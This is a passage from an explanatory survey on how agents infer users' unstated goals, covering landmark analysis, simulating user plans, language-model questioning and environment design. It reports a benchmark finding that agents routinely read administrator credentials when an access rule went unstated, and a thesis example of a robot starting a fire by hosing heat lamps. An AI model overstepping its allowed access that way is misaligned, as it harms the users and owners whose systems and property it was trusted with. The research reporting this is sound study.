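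The optimistic version suits goal recognition better than the search for unstated wishes. Suppose the agent marks the metro as possible on the tourist's map. The optimistic version includes the metro, so it treats the port, the ferry and the old town as avoidable and doesn't report them, even as possible landmarks. But all three are unavoidable if the tourist doesn't know about the metro. To find them, the agent needs a strict version that counts possible preconditions and ignores possible add effects. Pereira and Meneguzzi leave the use of possible preconditions to future work.

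Pereira tested the landmarks on thousands of goal recognition problems in 15 domains. Some tests also used overlooked landmarks, which the program found by checking the preconditions and effects of the observed actions. The table shows the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, for one of the two recognition methods.

| Landmarks used | 20% uncertain | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
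| Standard, ignoring the uncertain parts | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Definite, possible and overlooked | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Definite and overlooked | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Overlooked only | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

Possible landmarks raised the score by at most 0.01, while overlooked landmarks alone achieved nearly the full score. Watching what people did therefore helped far more than reasoning about the uncertain parts of the model. The tests were easier than real life because the true model was always one of the possible completions.

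### Expectations that are not landmarks

A user may count on something that happens only in the plan they have in mind. Suppose the route through the beach took one more move than the route through the market. The tourist would know that the market was avoidable but might assume that nobody would take the longer route.

The agent can look for such expectations by measuring how much longer the user's best plan becomes without a fact:

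$$c(f) = \ell(M \text{ without the actions that add } f) - \ell(M),$$

where $\ell$ is the length of the shortest plan and $f$ is false at the start. For a landmark, $c(f)$ is infinite. For the market in this example, it is 1. The agent could treat any fact above some threshold as a candidate, at the price of more questions and detours. On the original map, the two routes are equally long, so $c(f)$ is 0 for the market. If the tourist pictures the market route out of habit, only the tourist can tell the agent.

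Users also assume that certain things will never happen. To find these assumptions, the agent can list the facts that its chosen plan makes true but that no plan in the user's model could make true. On the city map, the only such fact is "at the station". A presumed model with too many plans is again more dangerous than one with too few, because the agent may take an event that would surprise the user for one they expect, and give no warning. Having too few plans leads only to unnecessary warnings.

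Neither list includes things the user knows could happen but trusts the agent to avoid, such as knocking over a vase. An agent can only anticipate those if it has general knowledge of what people want. Tulli and colleagues also leave to future work preferences about the whole course of a plan, such as wanting to stay at the port until sunset.

### Users who overlook a route or answer wrongly

Even a perfect copy of the user's map can mislead the agent if the user hasn't thought the map through. Mechergui and Sreedharan attribute badly specified goals partly to people's limited ability to work out what follows from their beliefs. A tourist might know all the paths near the hotel but overlook the route along the beach, and so assume that every route passes through the market. Because the beach route avoids the market, the market isn't a landmark of the tourist's map and the agent won't protect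 it. The opposite oversight is harmless, since a tourist who doesn't notice that the port is unavoidable can ask for it.

*Human irrationality* (2021) tested what happens when a robot infers people's preferences from their actions and wrongly assumes that they plan well. In one example, a simulated person looks at most four steps ahead and heads for a nearby reward without seeing a better one further away. The robot concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good as the distant one. Across the tests, wrongly assuming good planning made the robot's inferences worse, and this mattered far more than which kind of irrationality the person had.

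Answers to direct questions can be wrong too. Tulli and colleagues assume that users always answer correctly, which they consider reasonable for a first study. In their user study, however, only 68.1% of answers matched the ones the researchers expected.

Suppose each answer is right 68.1% of the time and 30% of tourists want to see the port. The chance that a tourist really wants the port is then 48% after a "yes" and 17% after a "no".

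With answers this unreliable, asking about the port is never the best choice under the earlier assumptions that the detour takes four moves and a question counts as two. If missing the port would be less bad than about 13 extra moves for a tourist who wanted it, the agent does better on average to skip it. Otherwise, it does better to include it without asking. Asking would be worthwhile only if answers were right more than about 86% of the time. Asking again helps only if the second answer doesn't repeat the same misunderstanding.

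### How much small errors matter

An agent that is wrong about what a person knows can misread what they want. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021), a paper on inferring people's goals from their behaviour, describes a shopper who notices only an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper also saw a cheaper, bigger pack concludes that they like flashy packaging. An agent that wrongly assumes the tourist knows about the metro makes a similar mistake when it takes the tourist's silence about the port for indifference.

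In simulations, Freedman and colleagues found that robots tended to become overconfident when they assumed the person had too few options, and underconfident when they assumed too many. If the person would choose the same thing from either set of options, the two errors cancelled out on average. The worst results came when the robot left out some of the person's real options and added ones the person didn't have, including one better than any real option. The two errors don't cancel in the search for unstated wishes, because asking one tourist an unnecessary question doesn't help another who misses the ferry.

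Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a tiny error in a model of human behaviour can make the inferred reward very wrong, even if the person mostly behaves as the model predicts. But their proof relies on the person departing from the model at exactly the actions the robot observes, which they consider unlikely in practice.

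They also proved a more encouraging result:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\, \mathbb{E}_s\left[D_{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\right].$$

The left side is the expected squared error in the inferred reward. On the right, $D_{KL}$ measures how much the person's real behaviour $\pi^*$ differs from the assumed behaviour $\tilde\pi$. The constant $c$ comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, the condition requires that if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further never makes vanilla a more likely choice again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that breaks this condition.

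If the person's only error is a false belief about what actions lead to, the difference in behaviour is at most

$$\frac{2|A|R_{max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta_P,$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $R_{max}$ is the largest possible reward, and $\Delta_P$ is the largest gap between the person's and the model's outcome probabilities for any action. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the limit is 800 times $\Delta_P$, so it guarantees little unless the error is very small.

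The experiments were more reassuring than the formula. Hong and colleagues recorded 10 people playing *Lunar Lander*. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash. As the assumed model of the players became more accurate, so did the inferred reward, and the experiments found no sign that a small error in the model caused a disastrous error in the reward.

Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They object that Hong and colleagues' measure can rate two rewards as almost identical even when the rewards rank all policies in opposite orders. Using a measure based on how rewards rank policies, they prove that standard methods can't guarantee a good inference if the assumed transition probabilities are even slightly wrong.

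The larger the stakes, the more a tiny error in the probabilities matters. A gamble that wins or loses 1,000 points with equal probability is worth nothing on average, but someone who believes the chance of winning is 51% will value it at 20 points.

This is a worst-case result over all possible rewards, and Skalse and Abate say that restricting the rewards might avoid it. It therefore doesn't contradict the *Lunar Lander* results, where only the landing pad's position was unknown. The search for unstated wishes is also restricted, since the agent only has to learn which of a few candidates the user wants.

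Errors affect landmarks differently from inferred rewards. If the agent's version of the tourist's map includes a one-in-a-thousand chance that someone walking to the beach gets a lift to the old town, the port and the ferry are no longer landmarks. But if the agent thinks the ferry sails 10% of the time and the tourist thinks it sails 99%, the landmarks stay the same. The agent therefore needs to know what the user thinks is possible, but not the exact probabilities.

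A user who is 99.9% sure of passing the port has almost as much reason to leave it out of the request as one who is certain. Before extracting landmarks, the agent should therefore remove from the presumed model any outcomes the user would consider too unlikely to matter.

Even a perfect model of the user's beliefs wouldn't show what the user wants. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) calls a model of someone's beliefs complete if any two sets of values that would produce the same feedback also agree on the value of every course of action. When the feedback is silence about the port, the model fails this test, because the tourist would be silent whether or not they wanted to see it.

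### Signs of a bad model and ways to check it

Freedman and colleagues point out that a robot can easily tell its model is wrong when a person chooses something the model treats as impossible. They recommend that the robot then fall back on a safe default. A question about a bus that isn't on the presumed map should likewise make the city agent fall back on a safe default.

An unnecessary request is a subtler sign. If the tourist asks to go "by way of the port" and the port is unavoidable on the presumed map, the tourist may know a way around it. The agent should also be suspicious if a question about the market puzzles the tourist.

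These signs mainly reveal plans that are missing from the presumed model. Extra plans in the model are harder to notice, because everything the user does is still possible in it. The agent has to look for them, and an easy way to start is to ask the user, "How do you expect to get there?"

If the tourist describes a complete route that works on their own map, the route must include every landmark of that map. Suppose the agent has wrongly added the bus to the map it presumes the tourist has, and the tourist describes walking through the market to the port and taking the ferry to the old town. That route takes five moves, but the presumed map has a three-move route by bus. Either the tourist doesn't know about the bus or they prefer the ferry, and the agent should find out which.

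The description may also reveal a missing connection. If the agent has left out the walk from the hotel to the beach and the tourist describes going that way, the agent can add it. If the tourist describes the market route, the description won't reveal the omission, so the agent should ask, "Could you also get there without going through the market?"

To choose follow-up questions, the agent can add or remove one doubtful connection at a time and check whether the landmarks change. Asking "Do you know any way to get to the old town or the museum without the ferry?" would check for 8 of the 12 connections that remove a candidate when wrongly added. This question is about what the tourist believes, so the agent still has to ask whether they want the boat ride.

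When many users share a presumed model, as tourists with the same guidebook might, a designer can put these questions to a few of them before the agent relies on the model. People skip steps when they describe a route, so the designer should ask about any gaps. A tourist who says "I'll take the ferry" may not think to mention the port.

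## Asking for a plan or relying on a language model instead

When a user describes a whole route, the agent can use it to check its presumed model. The agent can also look for unstated wishes in the route, without computing any landmarks.

### Working from the user's own plan

Mechergui and Sreedharan built their method around a plan the user supplies. In their example, someone asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The robot's quickest plan uses the nearest tea leaves, the poor ones at the bottom of the kitchen cupboard. The user wants good leaves but hasn't said so. The user's plan is to fetch a ladder, put it next to the cupboard, climb it, take down the good leaves and make the tea. The user doesn't know the robot can't climb ladders.

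The robot can't follow this plan, but it can simulate it in the user's model and see how things would end up. It assumes that the plan would give the user everything they want. Let $G$ be the stated goal, $G^*$ everything the user wants to be true at the end, and $S_H$ the final state of the simulation. Then

$$G \subseteq G^* \subseteq S_H.$$

The final state is an upper bound on what the user wants. Here it includes good leaves in the tea, a ladder next to the cupboard and the fact that the robot has used the ladder. The robot wouldn't need to ask anything if it could reach a state with all these facts in its own way, but it can't use the ladder.

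To choose a question, Mechergui and Sreedharan estimate how likely each answer is to settle whether the robot can satisfy the user. If $p(f)$ is the probability that the user wants fact $f$, the value of asking about it is

$$V_Q(f) = p(f)\,V(f \in G^*) + (1 - p(f))\,V(f \notin G^*).$$

Computing $V$ exactly would mean testing every combination of possible wishes, so the method uses a lower bound. A "yes" is worth 1 if the robot can't achieve $f$ at all. Otherwise, the value of an answer is the product of the probabilities of the facts that the robot can't achieve together, leaving out $f$ if the answer was "no".

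Suppose there is a 50% chance that the user cares about the ladder. The ladder is the only fact the robot can't achieve, so a "yes" is worth 1. After a "no", there is nothing to multiply, which also counts as 1, so the question is worth 1. Asking about the leaves is worth only 0.5, so the robot should ask about the ladder first. If the user says "no", the robot can make the tea with good leaves.

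One question should be enough, but Mechergui and Sreedharan report an average of 4.2 over ten runs and a maximum of 8. That average is close to the 4.5 questions expected from asking about eight facts in random order, so the program may have treated all the questions as equally valuable, which would happen if it gave the ladder a probability of 1.

Another test of the method used 25 standard planning problems, with one fact deleted from each goal to create a hidden wish. The last two columns cover only the problems in which the agent had to ask something.

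| Domain | Problems with no questions | Facts it could ask about | Average questions, added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 0 of 5 | 29 | 26.0 |
| Driverlog (deliveries by truck) | 4 of 5 | 23 | 14.1 |
| Elevator | 3 of 5 | 49 | 20.7 |
| Logistics | 2 of 5 | 36 | 30.9 |
| Rover | 4 of 5 | 55 | 29.3 |

The agent needed no questions in 13 of the 25 problems, because it could reach everything in the user's expected final state. An agent that made the same check and then asked about every fact in a fixed order would have done just as well on these problems. Choosing questions by value could help only in the other 12, where the method saved about 10% of the questions in Blocksworld, 14% in Logistics, and around half in the other three domains.

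### Final states and things that happen on the way

On the city map, simulating the tourist's plan yields only the final state "at the museum", whether the tourist walks through the market or along the beach. The agent can reach that state by metro, so it asks no questions and skips the port, the ferry and the old town.

A final state reveals wishes about things that last, such as the quality of the tea. It would also reveal the wish for a view of the harbour if the model recorded "has seen the harbour from the water", since nothing later makes that false.

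Mechergui and Sreedharan note that planners can turn requirements about the route into facts about the final state, as the marker facts used earlier for planning detours do. With a marker for each place, a tourist who plans to go through the market has four candidates: the market, the port, the ferry and the old town. The agent asks about the ferry, which it can't reach. If the tourist doesn't want the ferry ride, the seven-move trip covers the other three candidates, because it already goes through the market.

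The user's complete plan includes every landmark, so asking for it produces at least as many candidates as landmark analysis. It may also produce extra candidates, such as the market. These can be useful because they include things the user expects out of habit.

Having the user's plan also helps when the agent's presumed model contains a route the user doesn't know, such as the old bus from the beach. The port and the ferry are still in the tourist's plan, so they remain candidates. The agent has to know what the actions in that plan do, but not which other routes the tourist has in mind.

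Mechergui and Sreedharan also suggest adding facts for things that are not true, to cover unwanted side effects. On the city map, "has never been at the station" is true at the end of the tourist's plan but false at the end of every trip the agent can make. The agent would therefore ask whether the tourist minds taking the metro.

Asking users for a plan requires them to produce a complete one, but many people ask an agent for help because they don't want to plan.

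### Having a language model name the hidden goals

A language model might be able to infer the missing goals directly. Sikes and Sreedharan tested this with 500 problems from five planning domains. They hid between one and five goal facts from the robot. In the rent example, the hidden goal might be to pay by credit card, while the robot knows only that it should pay the rent. The researchers also added two to four false facts to the starting situation in the human's model. As a result, the human's plan was shorter than it should have been and didn't work for the robot.

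Four open-weight language models (Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen) received both versions of the problem, with the human's goals removed, along with the human's plan. They were then asked for all of the human's goals. An answer counted as fully correct only if it included every goal and no others.

None of the models asked a question without being told to. This is weak evidence about how they would behave with a real user, because the prompts requested a final answer in a set format and nobody was there to reply.

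In a second experiment, Sikes and Sreedharan told the models to write questions. A fifth model, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that had access to the true goals, played the human and answered them. The models then tried again to name the goals. Llama didn't take part because most of its runs had failed to finish in the first experiment. Mistral's results cover only Blocksworld.

The table shows the percentage of fully correct answers before and after asking, for two wordings of the prompt.

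| Domain | Gemma, wording 1 | Gemma, wording 2 | Qwen, wording 1 | Qwen, wording 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 13 → 42 | 11 → 47 | 19 → 27 | 18 → 28 |
| Childsnack | 20 → 18 | 17 → 22 | 24 → 13 | 20 → 11 |
| Driverlog | 31 → 32 | 16 → 30 | 39 → 31 | 33 → 36 |
| Rovers | 22 → 21 | 13 → 25 | 52 → 37 | 43 → 32 |
| Satellite | 4 → 8 | 1 → 10 | 12 → 11 | 1 → 11 |

Asking helped Gemma a great deal in Blocksworld, but Qwen did worse after asking in four of the five domains with the first wording and in two with the second. One likely reason is that the answers it received led it to add goals nobody had. With the first wording, the share of Qwen's own answers that contained extra goals rose from 11% to 36%. An agent that acted on those extra goals would make unnecessary detours.

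The simulated human was also far more helpful than a tourist could be. It often listed every goal, which a tourist who thinks the port is unavoidable could not do, though at other times it made false statements, such as that the robot's list of goals was complete. Even with the simulated human's help, no model got more than half of the answers fully right in any domain, so the models had trouble both getting the answers and using them.

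Some of the models' questions would work on a real user. In one Rovers problem, the human's plan included calibrating a camera, so a model asked whether the human wanted a picture. A question like this gives the user something specific to accept or reject.

These results don't show whether a language model would do better or worse than landmark analysis. Sikes and Sreedharan chose the hidden goals at random. Their models of the humans also included every option the robot had, plus help that didn't exist, so the robot couldn't skip any landmarks in those models except the false starting facts.

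### Whether stronger models ask

Larger models ask questions without special instructions, especially when they can't finish the job without an answer. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed information from long tasks and gave agents a tool for asking a simulated user about it. On tasks that used online tools, GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of runs and Claude Opus 4.5 in 73%. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 47% of the incomplete tasks at least once in three tries when it couldn't ask questions, and 78% when it could. With full instructions, it solved all of them.

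How often a model asks depends heavily on the setting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 73% of runs on the tool tasks but only 11% on programming tasks. It asked 266 questions in 300 runs when Pu and colleagues told it the user was sitting there waiting to help, and 124 when they told it the user was very busy.

Questions can also come too late. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) recorded 100 sessions per model on incomplete office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52 of its sessions. Its first question came 43% of the way through on average, by which point an agent may already have bought the metro ticket.

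The gap in the tourist's request is harder to notice, because the agent can reach the museum without knowing about the port. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. It tests five models from the GPT-5.6, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.3 families on several versions of 48 computer tasks, with each version leaving out or blurring a different kind of information. The agents asked for information in 31.8% of runs when the goal was missing, but in 4.9% when only a constraint was missing, such as which files they weren't allowed to open.

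In the runs with a missing constraint, the agents completed the task 77.5% of the time, about as often as with full instructions. They kept to the unstated constraint in 4.7% of runs, and never did both in the same run. When asked to create a storage bucket, the agents kept to the rules in all three runs with full instructions. When the rule was left out, they read an account profile and a set of administrator credentials every time.

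Better answers to the agents' questions would have helped little, because the agents rarely asked any. Huang and colleagues estimated that if every run that included a question had gone as well as the same task with full instructions, the share of runs that kept to the constraint would have risen only from 4.7% to 9.4%.

An unstated rule about credentials differs slightly from an unstated wish to see the port, because the user may not think breaking the rule is impossible. But in both cases, the task looks complete to the agent. Landmark analysis is useful here because it produces a candidate requirement even if the agent hasn't noticed a problem.

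The software around the model also affects how often it asks. Across all the incomplete versions, agents running in the program NullClaw asked in 26.6% of runs, compared with about 10% in the three other programs. Training can also make questions more useful. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model trained to ask programmers questions they can answer about things that affect the task. The model matched GPT-5's success rate with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

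A language model could be more useful for estimating how likely the user is to want each candidate than for finding the landmarks, which the relaxed removal test already does fast enough. It was trained on a lot of text about tourists, so it would probably estimate that more of them look forward to a ferry ride than to a metro station.

### Changing the environment

A designer can sometimes prevent the problem before anyone makes a request by changing the robot's environment. *Reducing Goal State Divergence with Environment Design* (Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan, 2026) describes a method for finding the smallest set of changes that makes the robot's results match what people expect. Sikes's master's thesis of the same title (2025) explains the method in detail.

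In the thesis's example, someone asks a robot to water greenhouse plants that sit under heat lamps. They expect it to use a watering can and don't know that it can use a hose. The robot sprays the lamps, which shatter and start a fire. The designer could have moved the hose further away, covered the lamps or taken the hose out of the greenhouse.

Goal state divergence is the number of facts that differ between the final state the person expects and the one the robot reaches. The designer usually doesn't know which plan either of them will choose, so the method calculates two bounds:

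$$GD^{\uparrow} = \max_{\pi_H,\, \pi_R} |s_H \,\Delta\, s_R|, \qquad GD^{\downarrow} = \min_{\pi_H,\, \pi_R} |s_H \,\Delta\, s_R|.$$

Here $\pi_H$ is any plan that works in the person's model, $\pi_R$ is any plan that works in the robot's, and $s_H$ and $s_R$ are the states they end in. $\Delta$ denotes the facts that are true in only one of the two states.

If the upper bound is zero, the robot can't produce an outcome that differs from what the person expects. This is a strong guarantee, but it can require drastic changes. For example, removing the hose lowers the upper bound, but moving it further away doesn't, because the robot could still fetch it.

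Sikes tested the method on 125 pairs of models from five planning domains. The search took between about 4 and 118 seconds per problem, compared with 18 to 454 for a simpler search. It found changes that brought both bounds to zero in every domain, but the tests made this easy, so they are better evidence of the method's speed than of its usefulness. Sikes created each human model by deleting five facts from the robot's starting situation, so restoring those facts was always a solution. The goals also forced all plans to end in the same state, which kept the upper bound within its limit before the search began.

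Neither goal state divergence nor the final state of a user's plan captures what happens on the way. The divergence is already zero on the city maps because every trip ends at the museum. *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design* (Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan, 2024) points out that extra facts can record the states a robot has passed through. But adding such a fact for every place would make the upper bound too strict, because the tourist might expect to walk through the market or along the beach, and no single trip by the agent could match both expectations.

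A designer could avoid this by adding markers only for the landmarks of the tourist's map. The upper bound is then zero exactly when every trip on the agent's map passes through the port, the ferry and the old town. Closing the direct metro line to the museum would make every trip pass through the old town. To make every trip also pass through the port and the ferry, the city would have to bring back the ferry and stop the metro from the hotel, which would be absurd.

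A notice at the hotel desk about the metro and the ferry would take much less effort, and would give tourists who wanted to see the port a reason to say so. The upper bound would still be above zero, because the tourist and the agent could choose different routes on the same map. A designer who required a bound of zero would therefore reject the notice, even though it is the most sensible fix.

Environment design makes more sense for software, where removing an option can be easy and affect few people. A bank whose customers all expect to pay rent by credit card could stop its chatbot from paying rent out of checking accounts.

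### Choosing a method

Landmark analysis fits best when many users share a known set of beliefs, make short requests, and care about what happens on the way. Tourists with the same outdated guidebook meet all three conditions. If a user has already written a plan, the agent should use it, with markers, before guessing what else the user believes. For a one-off request in a setting that nobody has modelled, a language model may be the only practical choice, and the designer should tell it to ask about specific things its plan would skip.

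| Method | What it needs from the user | What it guarantees | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark analysis | Beliefs the agent can estimate, and answers about particular facts | With an exact test and a correct presumed model, every wish the user thought unavoidable becomes a candidate | The presumed model includes a route the user doesn't know, or the user knew the wish was avoidable |
| Final state of the user's plan | A complete plan, and answers about particular facts | Covers every wish about the outcome that the plan would fulfil in the user's model | Misses what happens on the way unless the model has markers, and users skip steps |
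| Language model | A request, and answers if it asks | Nothing | Rarely asks when it can finish without an answer, and may add goals the user doesn't have |
| Environment design | Beliefs the designer can estimate, but no answers | If the upper bound is zero, the outcome matches what the user expects | The designer can't make the change, or it removes options that other people want |
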